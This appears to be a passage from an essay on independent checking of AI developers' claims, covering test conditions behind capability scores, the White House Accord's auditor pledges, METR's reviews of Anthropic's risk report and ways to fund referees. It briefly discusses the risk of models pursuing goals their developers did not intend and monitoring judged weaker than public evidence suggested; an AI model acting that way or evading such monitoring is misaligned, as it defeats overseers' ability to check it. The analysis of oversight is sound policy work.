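Most disputes over capability demonstrations concern true scores reported without some of the test conditions, and these are harder to judge. Meta's Chatbot Arena rating for Llama 4 and Axiom's "perfect 12/12" on the Putnam exam are both examples. Whether such a statement is legally misleading depends on how customers or investors would understand it and whether it affected their decisions. Neither example shows that anyone broke the law. The rules on misleading statements also don't require a fair test, so a developer may choose a weak opponent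 as long as it describes the match accurately.

Securities law will matter more to developers that sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the registration document required before such a sale, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission by late October 2026. A listed company has many more shareholders who may look for misleading statements if the share price falls. Before it announces a record score, its lawyers therefore have a reason to ask how many attempts the score took.

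### The White House Accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 have promised to let outsiders in, but for a different purpose. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of oversight:

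- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them too;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The accord set no dates. In December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

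None of this covers public claims about what a model can do. The accord mentions capabilities because some are dangerous, so an auditor might check whether a company would notice that its model can break into a power station's network. The auditor has no duty to check how many attempts went into the company's olympiad score.

The companies could fairly easily extend the auditors' task from safety tests to capability demonstrations, since an auditor with access to test records could check both. This would also help with safety, because an auditor who saw both sets of records could ask why a model got a thousand attempts at a hacking contest and only one at a test of whether it is dangerous.

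The accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it does not specify who is qualified to carry out an assessment or how they should handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter qualifications, but the objection is accurate.

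### METR's reviews of Anthropic

An outsider can examine confidential material and still publish conclusions, as METR did at Anthropic. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic had argued that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

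METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public version could not have discovered.

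Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe the limits of their review in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing. METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, and none of these changes altered a conclusion.

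By then, Anthropic had announced a different arrangement. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. On 5 November, METR published two documents from a high-access assessment, one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and one on the matching section of the risk report.

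| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other confidential data |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto the review or remove passages | Remove confidential information |
| What it removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative about the speed of research |

In November METR saw much more but could show readers less of what mattered. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that material had been removed, to say whether its findings depended on that material, and to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*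 (2026), METR again accepted that the risk from the July models was low, but thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough for this role. METR discloses that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic announced the new terms a month after the essay appeared, and they answer part of the concern about authority. METR can now publish against the company's wishes, but that does not oblige Anthropic to keep the team.

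Ajeya Cotra, who works on such investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Cotra writes that this would make it harder for companies to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. Cotra admits that perfect openness is impossible and that the prompts and code from one of METR's own investigations were not published.

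Cotra also thinks that companies' claims about safety are mostly too vague to verify. Claims about contest results are far more precise. A referee with the logs could check all three parts of the claim "Our system scored 35 points within the students' time limit, without human help." METR's model of confidential access should therefore work better for capability demonstrations than for the safety questions it was designed for.

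### Developers' objections

Trade secrets are a real concern, but some outsiders have still had access to internal models. METR's progress report describes access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. A referee for an olympiad needs less access than that, because it can send problems to the model and count the answers without learning how the company trained it. If the exact amount of computing power is too sensitive to publish, the referee could give a range, such as 1,000 to 10,000 processor-hours.

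The main cost is experts' time. First Proof's marking in June took about 15 working days per system. At an assumed $1,000 a day, that is $15,000 per entrant, which is a serious expense for a university team, though trivial for OpenAI. Desai warns that expensive assessments could also shut out small developers. Automatic judges and proof checkers reduce the cost on tasks where they can be used.

Delay matters because developers want to announce first. Referees can be reasonably quick, and First Proof published its October results nine days after the last run, but nine days is too long if a rival can announce sooner. A common publication date would solve this, but only if the rivals enter the same contest and would each lose something, such as their official marks, by announcing early.

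Developers also worry that a referee will run their system badly. Momus's corrupted calls at First Proof and OpenAI's complaint about the ARC-AGI-3 harness show that this can happen. The developer could supply the harness and test it on practice problems with the referee, who would then run it alone under retry rules that both had agreed on beforehand. This would remove most accidental failures without letting the developer intervene once it had seen the problems.

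### Who should pay the referees

The source of a referee's income affects what kind of favour the referee might be tempted to do.

| Source of money | Likely temptation | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A fee from the developer under test | Pleasing the client to get hired again | Payment in advance, and someone else chooses the referee |
| A fund that several developers share | Avoiding rules that all of them dislike | Pledges for several years, with no donors on the governing board |
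| Public money | Favouring national companies or the government's policy | A fixed budget and published reports |

Direct fees are the simplest way to pay auditors, and the accord relies on them, since each company hires its own auditor. They also leave the auditor most exposed to pressure, because the company can move all its business to another firm. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. A small firm that earns most of its income from one developer would not meet the second criterion.

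A pooled fund gives each developer less power. If the accord's six signatories paid equal shares, one that left over a dispute would take away a sixth of the budget. Referees would have little reason to favour Google over OpenAI, but they might still be reluctant to cap computing power if all six objected. First Proof reduces developers' influence further by combining company donations with foundation grants. METR credits its donors for its recent hiring, and such donors may have strong views about AI themselves.

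Public money would free referees from the companies, but governments want their national industries to succeed, and they can cut a referee's budget after an embarrassing report. Early public funding also looks unlikely in the United States. Mascellino reports that President Trump said AI firms should police themselves.

A pooled fund seems the most practical choice for capability demonstrations, because a contest already brings several developers together and can charge each the same entry fee before any of them sees the problems. The organiser should then assign the referees itself. Developers would still pay for the marking, but none could choose the referees or withhold the fee after a low score.
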